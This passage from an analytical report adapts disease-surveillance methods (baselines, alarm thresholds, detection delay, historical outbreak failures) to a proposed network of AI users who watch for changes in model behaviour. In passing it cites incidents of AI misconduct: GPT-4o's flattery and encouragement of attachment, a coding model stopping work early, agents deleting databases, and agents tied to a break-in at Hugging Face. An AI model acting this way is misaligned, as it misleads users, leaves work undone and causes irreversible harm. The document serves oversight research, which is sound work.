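The question members are asked matters as much as the blinding. Some users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, so asking "which answer is better?" might have led members to report the fault as an improvement. To detect shifts in behaviour, the network should ask a narrower question, such as which reply agrees too readily.

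A pinned model is an imperfect baseline because faults in the machines that serve it can affect its performance. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 degraded Sonnet 4, so a network that had pinned that model would have seen every other model appear to improve by comparison. Developers also withdraw old versions, as OpenAI initially did with GPT-4o.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids both problems if the network runs it on its own computers and never changes it. It will be weaker than the product under test, but its ratings can show how the raters have changed. If members' average rating of this model falls from 7.0 to 6.4 over three months, while their rating of a commercial product falls from 8.0 to 7.1, about two-thirds of the product's decline probably comes from rising expectations.

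Resetting the tests at each known release prevents an old model's record from distorting the baseline for a new one. The r/ChatGPT monitor allows for this. Resetting also adds false alarms, because each reset starts a new test with its own chance of error. With four releases a year and a 10% limit on the chance of a false alarm in each period between them, the network should expect these tests to produce, on average, at most one false alarm every two and a half years. No one can reset a test for an update that the developer has not disclosed.

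The greatest danger in resetting the baseline is that the organisers may lose the evidence they need. A release is when a model is most likely to change, and a baseline that starts on release day treats whatever the new model does as normal. If GPT-4o encouraged attachment from its first week, a test that began that week could have detected only the later growth. Before starting a new baseline, the organisers should compare the new model's first weeks with the old model's last ones, using the same members and tasks.

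## How much speed must be given up to avoid false alarms?

A network can avoid false alarms by waiting for more reports before it raises an alarm, or by raising it early and testing the model before anyone acts. Both take time, and how much that matters depends partly on how long the change has already gone unnoticed.

### Where the time goes

*Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, divides the time between exposure to a disease and the start of a public health response into stages, so that evaluators can see which stage is slow. The stages include the first symptoms, the visit to a doctor, the transfer of records and the automated alert. A network of AI users has five such stages, and the cases in earlier sections give rough times for each.

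| Stage | A fast case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Change to first encounter | A day or less: GPT-4o's flattery | Six months: GPT-4o's skill at chess, until a blogger found the right prompt |
| Encounter to recognition | Minutes: a researcher tries an attack on a test server | Six weeks: Willison's view of Opus 4.5, from release to his January post |
| Recognition to report | Same day: Slatton's chess result | 25 days: the Claude Code user whose program kept catching the model stopping early |
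| Report to alarm | About two days: OpenAI and the flattery | About three weeks: Anthropic and the complaints of August 2025 |
| Alarm to confirmation | Same day: the proof that checked the Jacobian counterexample | More than a week: the Claude Code bug that deleted reasoning |

The wait before a panel first encounters a behaviour is the part of the delay that varies most, and no choice of threshold can shorten it. A panel of 500 users would take about five weeks on average to encounter a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

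Organisers have more control over the middle stages. If members save everything for a weekly form, that alone delays reports by an average of three and a half days. OpenAI made its first fix to GPT-4o about three days after the release began, so a panel that reported only once a week would probably not have helped. Members need a way to report striking results immediately, as well as the weekly form. Official channels can be slower still. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, while people responding to an emergency may need the information within hours or minutes.

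### The trade-off between delay and false alarms

Lowering a threshold makes real alarms come sooner but false ones more common. Researchers plot this trade-off as an activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* defines as the expected time to detection at each false-positive rate. The table gives four points on this curve for the network that tracks 50 types of report, each averaging 10 a week. The last column assumes that a change doubles reports of one type to 20 a week and that the increase lasts.

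| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average wait for the real alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 19 reports | 3 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 20 | 6 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 22 | 29 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| 24 | 3 years | 4.7 weeks |

No method can do better than a certain limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) restates a classical result for false alarms that are far apart:

minimum average delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

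Here γ is the average time between false alarms, and D is the average evidence each observation provides after the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) defines D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the data look before and after the change. If reports double from 10 a week to 20, D is 20 ln 2 − 10, or about 3.9 a week.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer always adds ln(10)/D to the delay. In this example that is 0.6 weeks, or about four days. Following 50 types of report instead of one, with no more false alarms in total, adds ln(50)/D, or about a week. *Decision support for the quickest detection of critical COVID-19 phases* found the same pattern in simulations of an epidemic detector. As the detector's threshold rose, the risk of a false alarm fell exponentially while the delay grew linearly.

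Simple weekly thresholds delay detection much more than the minimum needed to avoid false alarms. Raising the threshold from 19 reports to 24 makes false alarms about 60 times rarer, which should add about one week of delay but actually adds three. A CUSUM chart, which also uses evidence from earlier weeks, approaches the minimum delay as false alarms become very rare.

Small changes take longer to confirm. If reports rise from 10 a week to 15, D falls to about 1.1, and making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by at least two weeks. Doubling the panel would double D and halve that added delay, so a larger panel can be both quicker and more reliable.

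A network must give up more speed to limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, as anytime-valid tests do. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that the expected delay must then grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change. A test that has been running for years needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm than one that began last month.

### What evaluations of syndromic surveillance found

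Syndromic surveillance is meant to save time by not waiting for a diagnosis. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) measured how many false alarms this causes. They added 3,000 simulated anthrax attacks of three sizes to real records of clinic visits around Norfolk, Virginia. The alternative, waiting for a doctor to find the first case with a blood test, took about four days.

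| | One false alarm every 10 days | One every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Average time to detection | 3.1–3.6 days | 4.3–5.1 days |
| Attacks detected before doctors found a case | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average lead over doctors | About a day | About 8 hours |

Cutting false alarms by three-quarters delayed detection by less than two days, but that delay removed most of the system's lead over doctors. An AI panel would face a similar tradeoff, except that it would need to be faster than public complaints. If a fault is so obvious that thousands of people post about it within three days, a panel that waits four days to be sure adds little.

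New York City's surveillance system did worse with real outbreaks. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed 236 signals of vomiting or diarrhoea between November 2001 and August 2004. The health department investigated 49 outbreaks in that period, and the system detected none of them. In 36 of them, few or no patients went to an emergency department. The system did detect large seasonal waves of norovirus and rotavirus.

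One of the missed outbreaks made 150 schoolchildren ill, and 65 of them went to a hospital that was not in the system. When Balter and colleagues added that hospital's records afterwards, the routine analysis produced a signal, but it was so ordinary that staff would probably have ignored it. An analysis of children aged 5 to 17 alone gave stronger signals. Counting vomiting and diarrhoea together would also have suited this outbreak better, because the routine analysis split one signal into two weaker ones by counting them separately. But when Balter and colleagues simulated daily analyses for four age groups, with the two symptoms counted both separately and together, they got 296 more signals a year. A network of heavy users that adds new categories of report after each missed change would also get more signals to check.

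Van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues (2010), in *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections*, ran a detection program on nearly eight years of Dutch hospital admissions. It found 35 clusters, including both large outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease that they used as a test. Analysing the data daily instead of weekly found one outbreak four days sooner and the other five days sooner, but it raised the number of signals in the two years concerned from 75 to 194. Even daily analysis would have detected only one of the two outbreaks before the national alarm, by two days.

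Some signals can be removed without slowing detection. When van den Wijngaard and colleagues set the program to ignore clusters lasting more than seven weeks, it gave 42% fewer signals and found both outbreaks just as quickly. The choice of method can matter even more. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* compared detection methods on small simulated outbreaks at false-alarm rates of about 5% and 1%. One common method caught 97% of outbreaks at the higher rate but only 27% at the lower one. A method that estimates whether the system is in a normal or an outbreak state caught 100% and 94%, though its average delay rose from 5.1 to 8.6 days, counting each miss as 28 days.

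Sentinel sites can miss most outbreaks even when false alarms are common. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* tested a network of health facilities in the Solomon Islands against simulated outbreaks. The network detected 12% of outbreaks that caused a small increase in patients and 41% of those that caused a very large one, with a false-alert rate of 11%.

Published lead times look better than this, but they often concern large, expected epidemics. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies, several of which reported warnings of seasonal epidemics about two weeks early. In France, for instance, pharmacy sales rose 2.25 weeks before general practitioners' reports and gave no false alerts.

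People on the spot may do better than any of these programs. *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System* (Straetemans, Altmann and colleagues, 2008) compared automatic signals in Germany with outbreaks that local health departments had reported. The departments caught more of the local outbreaks, and more of their reports were correct. This gives some support for asking sentinels to describe what they saw as well as supply numbers for a program to analyse.

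### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose that one real change a year doubles one of the network's 50 types of report for three weeks. With an alarm at 19 reports, the network has a 62% chance of catching it in each week, so it misses all three weeks about 6% of the time and catches the change about 94% of the time. Over the same year chance alone produces about 19 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

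0.94 / (0.94 + 18.7) ≈ 4.8%.

If a confirmatory test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity followed every alarm, it would confirm 0.85 real changes and 0.19 false alarms a year, so about 82% of confirmed alarms would be real. Each warning would be delayed by the days the test takes. All of these figures rest on assumptions, because nobody has measured how often models change in this way or how accurate such a test would be.

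The organisers could instead raise the threshold, or wait to see whether the count stays high for a second week.

| Rule for acting | Real changes caught | False alarms acted on | Share of actions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 reports | 94% | 19 a year | 5% |
| 24 reports | 51% | One every 3 years | 62% |
| 19 reports, two weeks running | 53% | One every 7 years | 80% |
| 19 reports, then the test | 85% | One every 5 years | 82% |

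Testing is clearly the best of these options if the test is as good as assumed, because it provides new evidence about the model. Waiting only adds more reports of the same kind, and it uses up the time that the early alarm gained. Yet Balter and colleagues observe that health department staff who have too little information to start an investigation often wait to see whether the signal continues the next day, and so lose the advantage of speed.

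The share of confirmed alarms that are real falls from 82% to less than half if the test's specificity is 95% instead of 99%, or if real changes come once every five years instead of once a year. If the test detects only half of the real changes, the network catches 47% of them, which is worse than simply raising the threshold to 24.

There is a serious possibility that a check will miss a real change, since in both Claude episodes the company's first checks failed to reproduce what users described. A check that finds nothing should therefore lower an alarm's priority but not close it, especially if new reports keep arriving.

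The measured rate of false alarms also depends on what counts as a true one. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* describes a system in Yemen that sent 2,075 alerts in 2013. Staff verified 1,561 of them as true, a positive predictive value of 75%. Only six turned out to be outbreaks, so the value drops to 0.3% if only outbreaks count. An AI network could report a similarly high value if it counted every accurate description of a strange answer as a true alarm.

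### Cheap checks first

England's health authorities deal with far more false alarms than this imaginary network would. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that analysed more than 12,000 data series and raised about 100 alarms a day. Of the 67,505 alarms recorded between August 2013 and October 2015, staff issued an alert for 62 and chose to monitor 380 more.

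The system is workable because most alarms get only a brief check. An analyst scores each one on its size, whether it repeats a recent alarm, whether other data sources show the same thing and whether it runs against the national trend. The analyst usually brings in a consultant epidemiologist only if the score is high. The epidemiologist then looks for unusual patterns by season, place, age and severity. Lake and colleagues also trained software on past decisions. Their best version for this purpose picked out 83% of the alarms that had led to an alert or to monitoring. Its inputs included the analysts' scores, so it could support the analysts but not replace them.

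A network of AI users could set a loose first threshold that triggers checks requiring little effort and a strict second one that triggers action. An analyst might first read the transcripts, confirm which version of the model each member was using, and ask a few other members to try the same prompt. Only alarms that still seemed real after these checks would go to a full evaluation.

Suppose the network lowers its threshold to 17 reports. False alarms rise to about 70 a year, but the average wait to detect a lasting doubling falls from 1.6 weeks to 1.3, a gain of roughly two days, less the time the preliminary check takes. If that check dismisses 80% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of real ones, about 15 alarms a year go on to the full test, compared with 20 under the earlier design. The network still catches about 85% of real changes, and about 86% of confirmed alarms are real.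 These figures assume the two checks make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same short prompts, they may both miss a fault that appears only in long sessions.

### What a delay or a miss would cost

Buckeridge and colleagues point out that one false alarm every ten days may be acceptable if staff can rule it out with little effort, but too many if each one sends investigators to several hospitals. The harm that a delay would cause matters as much. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that would occur while the organisers waited for a test, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile if

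*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If an unconfirmed alarm has a 5% chance of being real, acting on it is worthwhile only if waiting on a real alarm would do at least about 20 times as much harm as responding to a false one. Once a test has raised the chance to 82%, acting is worthwhile even if further delay would do only a quarter as much harm.

*C* can be fairly low for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can undo its response. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions overnight and restored the previous version in about a day. A developer could limit one feature or pause a staged release while the test runs, then lift the restriction if the test finds nothing.

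Doing this after every loose alarm would still put some part of the product under needless restriction for about 56 days a year, given 19 false alarms a year and a three-day test for each. If the developer did it for only the five most dangerous types of report, such as unexpected help with breaking into computers, the figure would fall to about six days. A rollback also cannot restore a database that an agent has deleted or retrieve stolen data.

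A model with downloadable weights is different because nobody can recall the copies, so the most important decision comes before publication. Even a weak alarm may justify delaying release by a week for more checks, since missing a dangerous capability could have permanent effects. Sentinels can inform that decision only if the developer gives them access before it publishes the weights.

After publication, an alarm can still help people defend themselves. For example, software maintainers can fix the flaws that the model finds, and other developers can test for the same ability before their own releases. Speed still matters, so while the network runs the confirmatory test, it should warn the people who would have to prepare and tell them how uncertain the alarm is.

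### How testing effort affects the delay

These calculations mostly concern the time after reports have begun to rise. With a capability gain, the longest delay may come earlier, before anyone has tried a task that would reveal it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model that delay mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place all dangerous capabilities on a single scale and assume that each test checks for a particular level of danger. Testers estimate an AI model's danger from the highest-level test it passes.

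If testing is equally thorough at every level, the chance that the tests have revealed that a model is past a danger threshold is

1 − e^(−r(y − y*))

where y is the model's true level, y* is the threshold, and r is the rate of detection per unit of danger, which rises with testing effort. The further a model is past the threshold, the more tests can reveal it. If thoroughness varies, the sum of r over all levels between the threshold and the model's true level replaces r(y − y*).

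In the illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI systems become one unit more dangerous with each step of progress.

| Testing | Average lag, if testers detect the crossing | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough at all levels | 0.5 steps | Close to zero |
| A quarter as thorough | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Thorough up to level 6, then very little | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
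| A quarter as thorough up to level 6, then very little | 1.27 steps | 40% |

Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the lag by only two-thirds. The average lag can also be misleading. In the last row, where testing above level 6 almost stops, it falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because testers never find some crossings they would otherwise have found late, and the average excludes missed crossings. A network that published only the speed of its successful alarms could likewise seem to improve while it was getting worse.

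The model assumes that tests never give false positives, so more testing is always better and there is no trade-off with false alarms. It also assumes that an AI system always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level, and that these failures give no information about easier tests. The model's steps measure AI progress, not weeks or months, and its numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations.

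Their main advice, to divide a testing budget between dangers close to the current frontier and more severe ones, is still useful for choosing what sentinels try. If every member keeps only tasks that today's models narrowly fail, the panel will follow gradual progress well. After a large jump, though, the new model will pass every task, and the panel will not know how far the model's abilities extend. Each member could therefore keep one task that seems nearly within reach and another that seems years away.

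## How has disease surveillance failed, and would the same failures recur?

Disease surveillance has failed both because important reports never reached the analysts and because the reports came to mean something different. A good threshold is of little use in either case. In 2009 and again in 2020, a new virus spread in the United States for weeks while the systems that counted symptoms showed nothing unusual. Other systems have failed because people changed their behaviour or sentinel sites stopped reporting. Nobody has run a warning network of AI users, so whether one would repeat these failures is a matter of judgement.

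### Influenza in 2009

CDC's outpatient network, ILINet, measures the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and it tracks flu well in an ordinary winter. But the new strain of influenza A(H1N1), often called swine flu, reached the United States near the end of the normal flu season, when a few extra patients with coughs and fevers made no visible difference to that share.

Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues (2013), in *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, reconstructed who knew what, and when.

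| Date (2009) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Earliest case that researchers later confirmed, in central Mexico |
| 15 March | A large outbreak of respiratory illness begins in La Gloria, a town in eastern Mexico |
| 28 and 30 March | Two children in southern California fall ill |
| 1 April | HealthMap, a website that gathers news of outbreaks, carries reports of a "mysterious" illness in La Gloria |
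| 12 April | Mexico tells WHO's regional office that the outbreak might be an international emergency |
| 14 and 17 April | CDC identifies the new virus in samples from the two children |
| 21 April | CDC publishes an alert |
| 23 April | Laboratories in Canada and the United States find the same virus in Mexican samples |
| 25 April | WHO declares an international emergency |

CDC identified the virus seven weeks after the earliest known case, and only because of two research projects. The first child, a boy of ten, went to a clinic that was testing an experimental diagnostic device. The device detected influenza A but none of the human subtypes it could recognise, so the study's rules required the clinic to send the sample to a reference laboratory. The second child, a girl of nine, went to a clinic in a surveillance study near the Mexican border. The US Naval Health Research Center ran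 both projects, according to *Department of Defense influenza and other respiratory disease surveillance* (Burke, Vest and colleagues, 2011).

Neither illness would have attracted attention otherwise. CDC's *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infection in Two Children* (2009) reported that both children had recovered uneventfully and that influenza was declining in their counties and across California. The girl's brother and cousin had also been ill, but nobody had tested them. No syndromic system in the country raised a statistical alert. But four of the earliest patients went to ILINet doctors, who arranged tests and flagged the results. The sentinel sites therefore helped through their laboratory samples, even though their counts showed nothing unusual.

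People also failed to put together the evidence they had. Veratect, a private firm that monitored outbreaks, issued an alert about La Gloria on 6 April, and WHO's regional office opened it three days later. By 7 April the Mexican national laboratory had samples from four parts of the country containing influenza A viruses that it could not classify. On 16 April, officials from Mexico, Canada and the United States spoke by conference call, but the Americans did not mention the virus that CDC had identified two days before. On 18 April, Mexican and Canadian laboratory officials concluded that the Mexican outbreak was probably something new and unrelated to influenza.

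Zhang and colleagues estimate that global alerts could have come about a week sooner at best, if laboratories had treated the Californian samples as urgent. Even by that earlier date, the virus had spread too widely to contain. They judge the response favourably overall, but two of them had led parts of Mexico's response, so their verdict deserves some caution. Their point about hindsight is persuasive. In May 2009, the Washington Post quoted Veratect's medical director as saying, "I suspect this is probably a false alarm." That December, he said the outbreak had worried him more than any other in his years of surveillance work.

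Once people knew what to look for, they found the new virus quickly. Two days after CDC's alert, a nurse at a high school in New York reported that about 100 pupils were going home with flu symptoms. Some pupils had just come back from Mexico. Within two more days, laboratory results pointed to the new virus. Mexico and the United States were also better prepared than most countries. In 2009, 106 of WHO's 193 member states had little or no surveillance even for seasonal influenza, according to *Advancing Laboratory Diagnostics for Future Pandemics*. A pandemic that began in one of those countries would probably have taken longer to recognise.

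A weekly count of odd reports from AI users would miss the first few cases of something new in the same way. California's rule of automatically sending unclassifiable samples to a better laboratory worked. A network could adopt a similar rule and send any transcript its analysts cannot categorize to a specialist within a day, even if only one member has submitted it.

OpenAI had the same trouble connecting warnings in the weeks before it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Connecting warnings from different companies would be even harder, because each developer sees only its own logs. A panel could help if its members used several companies' models, since they might notice that two models had gained the same ability in the same month.

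### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the figure that ILINet reports. Its estimates were ready about a day after each week ended, while CDC's took one or two weeks. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common search queries with CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. The result looked so good that it would have ranked ahead of any doctor in the Texas study described earlier.

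*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google Flu Trends' national estimates with CDC's figures over ten seasons. The last column below gives Google's estimate of the whole epidemic's size, measured as illness above the normal seasonal level, as a percentage of CDC's.

| Epidemic | Peak share of doctor visits, CDC | Peak share, Google | Google's total as a share of CDC's |
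|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (original model) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009 (updated model) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13 (updated model) | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

The original model missed the first wave of the pandemic almost entirely. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by researchers at Google and CDC, found that 48% of the model's search volume concerned complications of influenza, such as pneumonia and bronchitis. It also found that people searched for these less during the pandemic than the amount of illness would have predicted. Searches for "swine flu" soared, but the model did not include them, because Google had built it from searches in ordinary winters, when people were not searching for swine flu.

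Google rebuilt the model in September 2009, using data from the pandemic's first months and about 160 queries, most of them directly about flu symptoms. The new model tracked the autumn wave well nationally, but in New York City its estimates ran three weeks ahead of the epidemic. In the winter of 2012–13, it overestimated flu levels more than twofold. Olson and colleagues suspected that news coverage had made healthy people search for flu, but they couldn't check because Google had never disclosed the full list of queries.

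Google had also been changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting further search terms, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Either change could have increased flu-related searches without an increase in flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of newer tools for outbreak surveillance.

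These errors were easy to overlook because the usual check on such a system is its correlation with the official figures, and correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the true share of visits goes from 2% to 4% to 6% while the estimate goes from 1.0% to 1.1% to 1.2%, the correlation is perfect even though the estimate misses almost all of the increase. In New York City in the spring of 2009, Google's estimate rose by only 0.05 points for each point of real increase, yet it explained 78% of the variation from week to week.

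The measured fit also depends on which weeks are counted. For the whole country in that first wave, Olson and colleagues found a fit equivalent to a correlation of about 0.95, while Cook and colleagues found 0.29. Cook's group started counting a month earlier and left out the two weeks with the most media attention.

A monitor of public posts about AI could fail in the same way as Flu Trends. When the r/ChatGPT monitor used categories drawn from early posts, it missed the growth in posts about therapy, much as Google's model did not include "swine flu". A recruited panel would be less vulnerable to this problem because its members report their own use directly. But it would have the same weakness if it sorted reports with software trained on the previous year's reports. Developers can also alter the signal unintentionally, as Google did. For example, if a company added a button for reporting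 bad answers, members might send their complaints to the company instead of the network.

A network should keep checking its proxy against something slower and more reliable. For example, analysts could read a random sample of transcripts each month and compare the number of real problems they found with the number the software had found. They should compare totals as well as trends. Researchers discovered Google's errors because the CDC's doctors kept counting patients. A network that replaced its human readers with software would have no way to discover the software's errors.

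### When the news changes the reports

In the spring of 2009, newspapers and officials said children were at particular risk from the new influenza. Stoto (2012), in *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness*, argues that this belief distorted the surveillance data. Worried parents took children with mild symptoms to hospital, and doctors who had heard the same news were more likely to test them. The positive tests then seemed to confirm that children were the main victims.

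The clearest evidence comes from the emergency departments of 18 hospitals in the week beginning 27 April, when the pandemic was in the news but had probably reached few people in their area. Visits by children rose 19.7% from the previous week, while visits by adults rose 1.0%. The hospitals admitted 17.6% of the children, down from 23.2%, which suggests that many of the extra children were not very ill.

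Children probably caught this influenza more often than adults, but early figures exaggerated the difference. According to one CDC report, children aged 5 to 14 were infected at 14 times the rate of people aged 60 and over. Surveys that asked people about their symptoms suggested that children's risk was closer to twice that of adults. CDC later estimated that adults aged 18 to 64 were three times as likely as children to die of the disease. By then, officials had closed schools and recommended that children get priority for vaccination.

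The same circle could easily form around an AI model. Suppose a newspaper reports that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers. Members of a network try it on that task, some succeed, and reports of hacking ability rise, while nobody tries the model on chemistry. The organisers could reduce the problem by giving members a fixed set of tasks chosen independently of the news, and by asking anyone who makes an unusual report whether they tried the task because of something they had read.

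Comparing groups of reporters, as Dai and colleagues did with vaccine side effects, works less well when publicity affects one group more than the others. In the spring of 2009, publicity affected parents far more than other adults, so such a comparison could have made parents' worry look like a difference in risk.

A recruited panel can be much steadier than the public. During the same pandemic, the Netherlands relied on a network of 42 general practices with about 129,000 patients, and added 12 more practices in June. *Comparison of five influenza surveillance systems during the 2009 pandemic* (de Lange, Meijer and colleagues, 2013) found that the practices failed to report on 9.0% of days in 2009, compared with an average of 13.2% over the previous five years. So the pandemic did not make the doctors less reliable. Laboratories across the country recorded a small peak in virus detections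 that summer, at the same time as a peak in news coverage, but the doctors in the network did not report a peak.

That is good evidence that the panel resisted publicity in the summer. Whether it did so in the autumn is less certain, because news coverage and the doctors' reports both peaked in the week of 9 November. Coverage did not rise before reported illness did, but an effect that took only a day or two would not show up in weekly data. The network's strict definition may have helped. It required a sudden onset, a temperature of at least 38°C and a symptom such as a cough, which a parent's worry can't cause in a healthy child.

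### COVID-19 and the search for travellers

In January and February 2020, US health officials looked mainly for people who had caught COVID-19 abroad. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) reports that until 27 February, CDC recommended giving testing priority to people who had travelled to an affected area or been exposed to a known case. Until 24 February, only travel to China counted. Yet 1.74 million people flew to the United States from Europe's Schengen countries in February, 139,305 of them from Italy, according to *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* (Schuchat, 2020).

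In the six weeks to 27 February the country recorded 59 confirmed cases, all in people who had travelled or had met a known patient. Doctors did not routinely test people without those risk factors, so although the epidemic looked under control, the figures would have been much the same even if the virus had been spreading among them.

On 28 February a test found the virus in someone near Seattle who had not travelled. Bedford and colleagues compared the genomes of 455 viruses from Washington state and found that 84% probably descended from a single introduction. They estimated from the mutations accumulated since then that this branch had spread for three to six weeks before anyone detected it, and that infections had doubled every 3.4 days. At that speed, one infection becomes about 70 in three weeks and about 5,000 in six.

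Wider testing would have helped, though by less than those numbers suggest. The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting swabs from people with respiratory illness, including hospital and clinic patients and volunteers. Researchers tested 10,382 of its samples for the new virus. All 5,270 from 1 January to 20 February were negative. Of the 5,112 from 21 February to 15 March, 65 were positive, the earliest taken on 21 February. So even if the study had tested every swab on arrival, it would have found the virus only a week before 28 February. Finding it a week earlier would still have been useful, because about a quarter as many people would have been infected at that point. But in the earliest weeks the outbreak was too small to detect with a few thousand swabs.

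Symptom counts did no better than in 2009. Several systems were tracking respiratory illness, including in Seattle, but Schuchat reports that none detected an unusual trend because so many patients had seasonal influenza. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* also concludes that COVID-19 was too rare before 28 February to show up in emergency-department data.

Testing patients who had respiratory symptoms but not influenza was far more informative. In early March, officials in Santa Clara County, California, tested people with respiratory symptoms at four urgent care centres. Of these patients, 23% had influenza, and 11% of those who tested negative for it had the new coronavirus.

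Stored samples can also reveal what a definition left out. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* describes an analysis of 640 throat swabs that doctors had taken to look for influenza. The swabs came from people in Wuhan who had flu-like symptoms between October 2019 and January 2020, and nine contained the coronavirus.

A user network would be more likely to repeat this failure than any of the others. Its organisers would tend to base their forms on the last few incidents, so the forms would ask about flattery, deleted files and help with hacking. If analysts tested only the reports that matched one of those headings, they would keep confirming dangers they already knew about, and the absence of other dangers from the records would be very weak evidence that there were none.

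The Dutch network had a useful safeguard. Each practice swabbed two patients a week with influenza-like illness or, if it had none, two with some other acute respiratory infection. A panel could similarly choose ordinary sessions at random, with members' consent, and have someone read them closely for anything odd. Analysts who read 200 sessions a week would have an 87% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if it occurs in one session in 100, but only an 18% chance if it occurs in one in 1,000. Random reading can therefore find common behaviours that nobody expected, but finding rare ones requires other methods.

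### Sites that go quiet

In December 2017, four children died in an influenza outbreak at a school in Ghana's Ashanti region. The deaths raised doubts about the country's sentinel network, especially its six sites in the Greater Accra region, which had produced no alerts in five years. *Evaluation of the sentinel surveillance system for influenza-like illnesses* (Nuvey, Edu-Quansah and colleagues, 2019) examined those six sites, although the outbreak had happened elsewhere.

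The network was meant to detect unusual changes in influenza, identify the people most at risk, set alert thresholds and test for drug resistance. But nobody had set a threshold, so no number of cases could have triggered an alert. Five years without an alert were therefore not evidence that there had been no outbreak.

Each site was supposed to find five suspected cases a week, or 260 a year. Over five years the six sites should have found 7,800, but they found 2,948, or 38%. Five of the six missed their annual quota, though according to the evaluation's abstract, none of the six met it consistently. Some sites recorded as few as three suspected cases in a year. On average, 10.2 days passed between a patient's first symptoms and detection, and another two before a laboratory tested the sample.

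The laboratory tested only for influenza and found it in 219 samples. The other 2,729 patients had something else, and the network did not try to find out what. A new virus with similar symptoms would have appeared in the records as a negative result.

Even so, the evaluation gave the system top marks for timeliness, and all ten staff members who answered the question were satisfied with the feedback. An evaluator who uses a checklist of attributes can evidently give good marks to a warning system that cannot raise an alarm. A more demanding test would be to send in invented cases and see whether anyone responds.

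Tanzania's network had a similar problem in 2019. Shedura, Hussein and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the influenza-like illness sentinel surveillance system*, found that one of the network's 14 sites supplied 447 of the year's 1,731 samples and another only two. The laboratory missed its seven-day target for 63% of results, and staff left 40% of the case forms incomplete. The evaluators still judged the system's overall performance satisfactory.

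Neither evaluation established why some sites had almost stopped reporting. Fatigue could explain it, but so could a shortage of staff or money. Infrequent contact was probably not the reason in Accra, because the national laboratory telephoned the sites and visited them at least twice a week to collect samples.

Reporting from a panel of AI users would probably decline faster than it did at these clinics. Patients keep arriving at a hospital even if its staff lose enthusiasm, but a volunteer who loses interest or cancels a subscription may stop using the model altogether. If only 38% of members took part, as in Accra, the earlier panel of 500 would take about 66 weeks instead of 25 to produce its first report of a one-in-100,000 behaviour.

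With members' permission, software can record how many hours they use a model each day, so the organisers could at least tell within a week whether a silent member had worked for 30 hours and seen nothing or had left. They should set any quota in hours or tasks, never in the number of strange events. Members who had to find five strange events a week might invent some in quiet weeks and stop looking after the fifth in busy ones, so the total would stay level even when strange events became more common.

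### Which failures would be worse for AI?

The causes of these failures differ in how easily they would carry over to AI.

| Cause | Clearest case | Among AI users |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a case fits the last threat | Testing of travellers in 2020 | Worse |
| A proxy drifts away from what it stands for | Google Flu Trends | Worse |
| People hold warnings that they do not share or act on | Mexico and the United States in April 2009 | Probably worse |
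| Sites stop reporting | Greater Accra | More common, but quicker to notice |
| No laboratory test backs up the signal | Symptom counts in 2009 and 2020 | Milder for computer security, worse for biology |
| News changes what people report | Children in 2009 | Milder in a recruited panel than in public posts |

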